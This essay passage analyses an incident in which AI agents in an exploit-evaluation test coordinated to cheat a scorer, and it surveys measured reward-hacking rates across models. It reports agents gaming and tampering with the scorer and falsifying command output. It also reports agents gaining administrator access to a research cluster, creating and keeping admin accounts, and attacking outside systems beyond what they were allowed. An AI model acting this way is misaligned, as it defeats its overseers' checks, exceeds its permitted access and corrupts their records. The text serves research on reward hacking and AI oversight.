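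OpenAI's first account described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. That was broadly right, but later investigations found that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Most of them kept going for days even though they already had what they needed for a passing score.

The agents kept going because they were mistaken about the scorer. Some had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether a model found the flag by attacking the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no second check, but these agents thought they would fail it, so they looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt reports that the most common motive for joining the attack, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or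 tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solution to a particular task, or credentials and equipment that the agents could share. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

This is the closest real case so far to Cohen's agent with the sheet of paper. The agents ran experiments to find out whether their score depended only on the flag or also on how they got it. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted.

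That last detail fits Cohen's argument badly, because an agent that maximized its own score would not give up its own run to inform the others unless it expected something in return. The agents also received no reward during the test. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined, and nothing they did corrected their belief about it.

The behavior seems to have come from training. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original and copied it into its answer. It received a high reward, which reinforced this behavior. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This history is compatible with a habit of looking for shortcuts, as Turner would expect, but a habit alone doesn't easily explain days of reasoning about how a scorer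 works.

Tasks that the models had never solved made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hochberg's calculation, in which hidden cheating is the best option when a task is impossible, fits this situation well. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

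### Whether they sought control or resources

According to OpenAI, some of the agents stopped thinking about what would help with their own problem and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group. One reasoned that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Between 13 and 19 July, agents also obtained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Step 5 of the argument predicts that agents will collect things that are useful for almost any goal, and these agents did so with a fairly trivial goal. But they collected access to computers for the duration of a test, which falls far short of competing with people for energy.

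The evidence that the models tried to keep control is weaker. Agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it, and OpenAI later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Both look like attempts to keep access, but the agent that restarted the board did so to get help with a task and may not have known that it was restoring anything.

The agents tried hard to fool the scorer but made little effort to deceive their human overseers. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined, agents had deliberately falsified the record of a command's output, although every case the investigators saw was an obvious trial run. Agents also edited some logs, but not the ones the transcripts came from. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human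 reviewers. OpenAI's summary describes no agent that tried to prevent its own shutdown.

The agents were careful in some respects. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". The intruder made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Forlini suggested that the models may not even have regarded their work as cheating, but the reasoning that OpenAI published a month later shows that some of them had doubts. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of the goal.

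Other agents refused, including one that looked at the board, judged the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took for permission. This variety is hard to reconcile with a single, settled goal of maximizing reward. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions from its products. This is also hard to reconcile with such a goal, because an ideal reward maximizer would change its behavior so much only if the instructions changed the reward it expected.

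The incident weakens some of the reassurance from the differences between language models and AIXI. Each agent had fixed weights and a single task, which should have limited how far ahead it planned and how much it learned. The message board let agents get around both limits by building on discoveries from other runs and handing off work. One agent that had started much of the work passed it on to another with the same task and a larger budget. Together, the agents kept projects going for days.

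These findings depend on what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not reveal every motive. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the outside investigators did not check OpenAI's separate report. The investigators' evidence covers almost nothing after 13 July, so it can't explain why agents later took over OpenAI's cluster.

### How often current models cheat

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the model and the test. In 2025, telling a model not to cheat could be useless. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a cheating rate for that year of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested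 for cheating cheated*, 2026).

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found much lower rates on multi-step tasks, where a model could skip a check, guess the answer from surrounding information or tamper with functions used in its evaluation. Among 13 models from four companies, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

The models differ more on impossible tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five models each made 120 attempts at 20 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and in 238 of them they reported the test that made the problem impossible. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 27% of those cases. GPT-5.6 cheated 86% of the time, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas,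 which suggests that asking a model whether it would cheat is a poor way to predict whether it will.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks and likewise concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. More models tended to cheat on harder tasks. The study also illustrates how hard it is to count cheating, since in one task a behavior the researchers had listed as cheating turned out to be ordinary engineering in every model.

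The newest figures come from a public tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the highest rates.

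A difference this large between companies suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, at least the kinds that a test can catch. It doesn't show whether the models that rarely cheat are no longer inclined to interfere with their graders or have become better at recognizing tests.

Gray Swan's rate also combines very different acts, including tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent did the task badly, and perhaps hacked its reward, but it didn't tamper with its reward channel.
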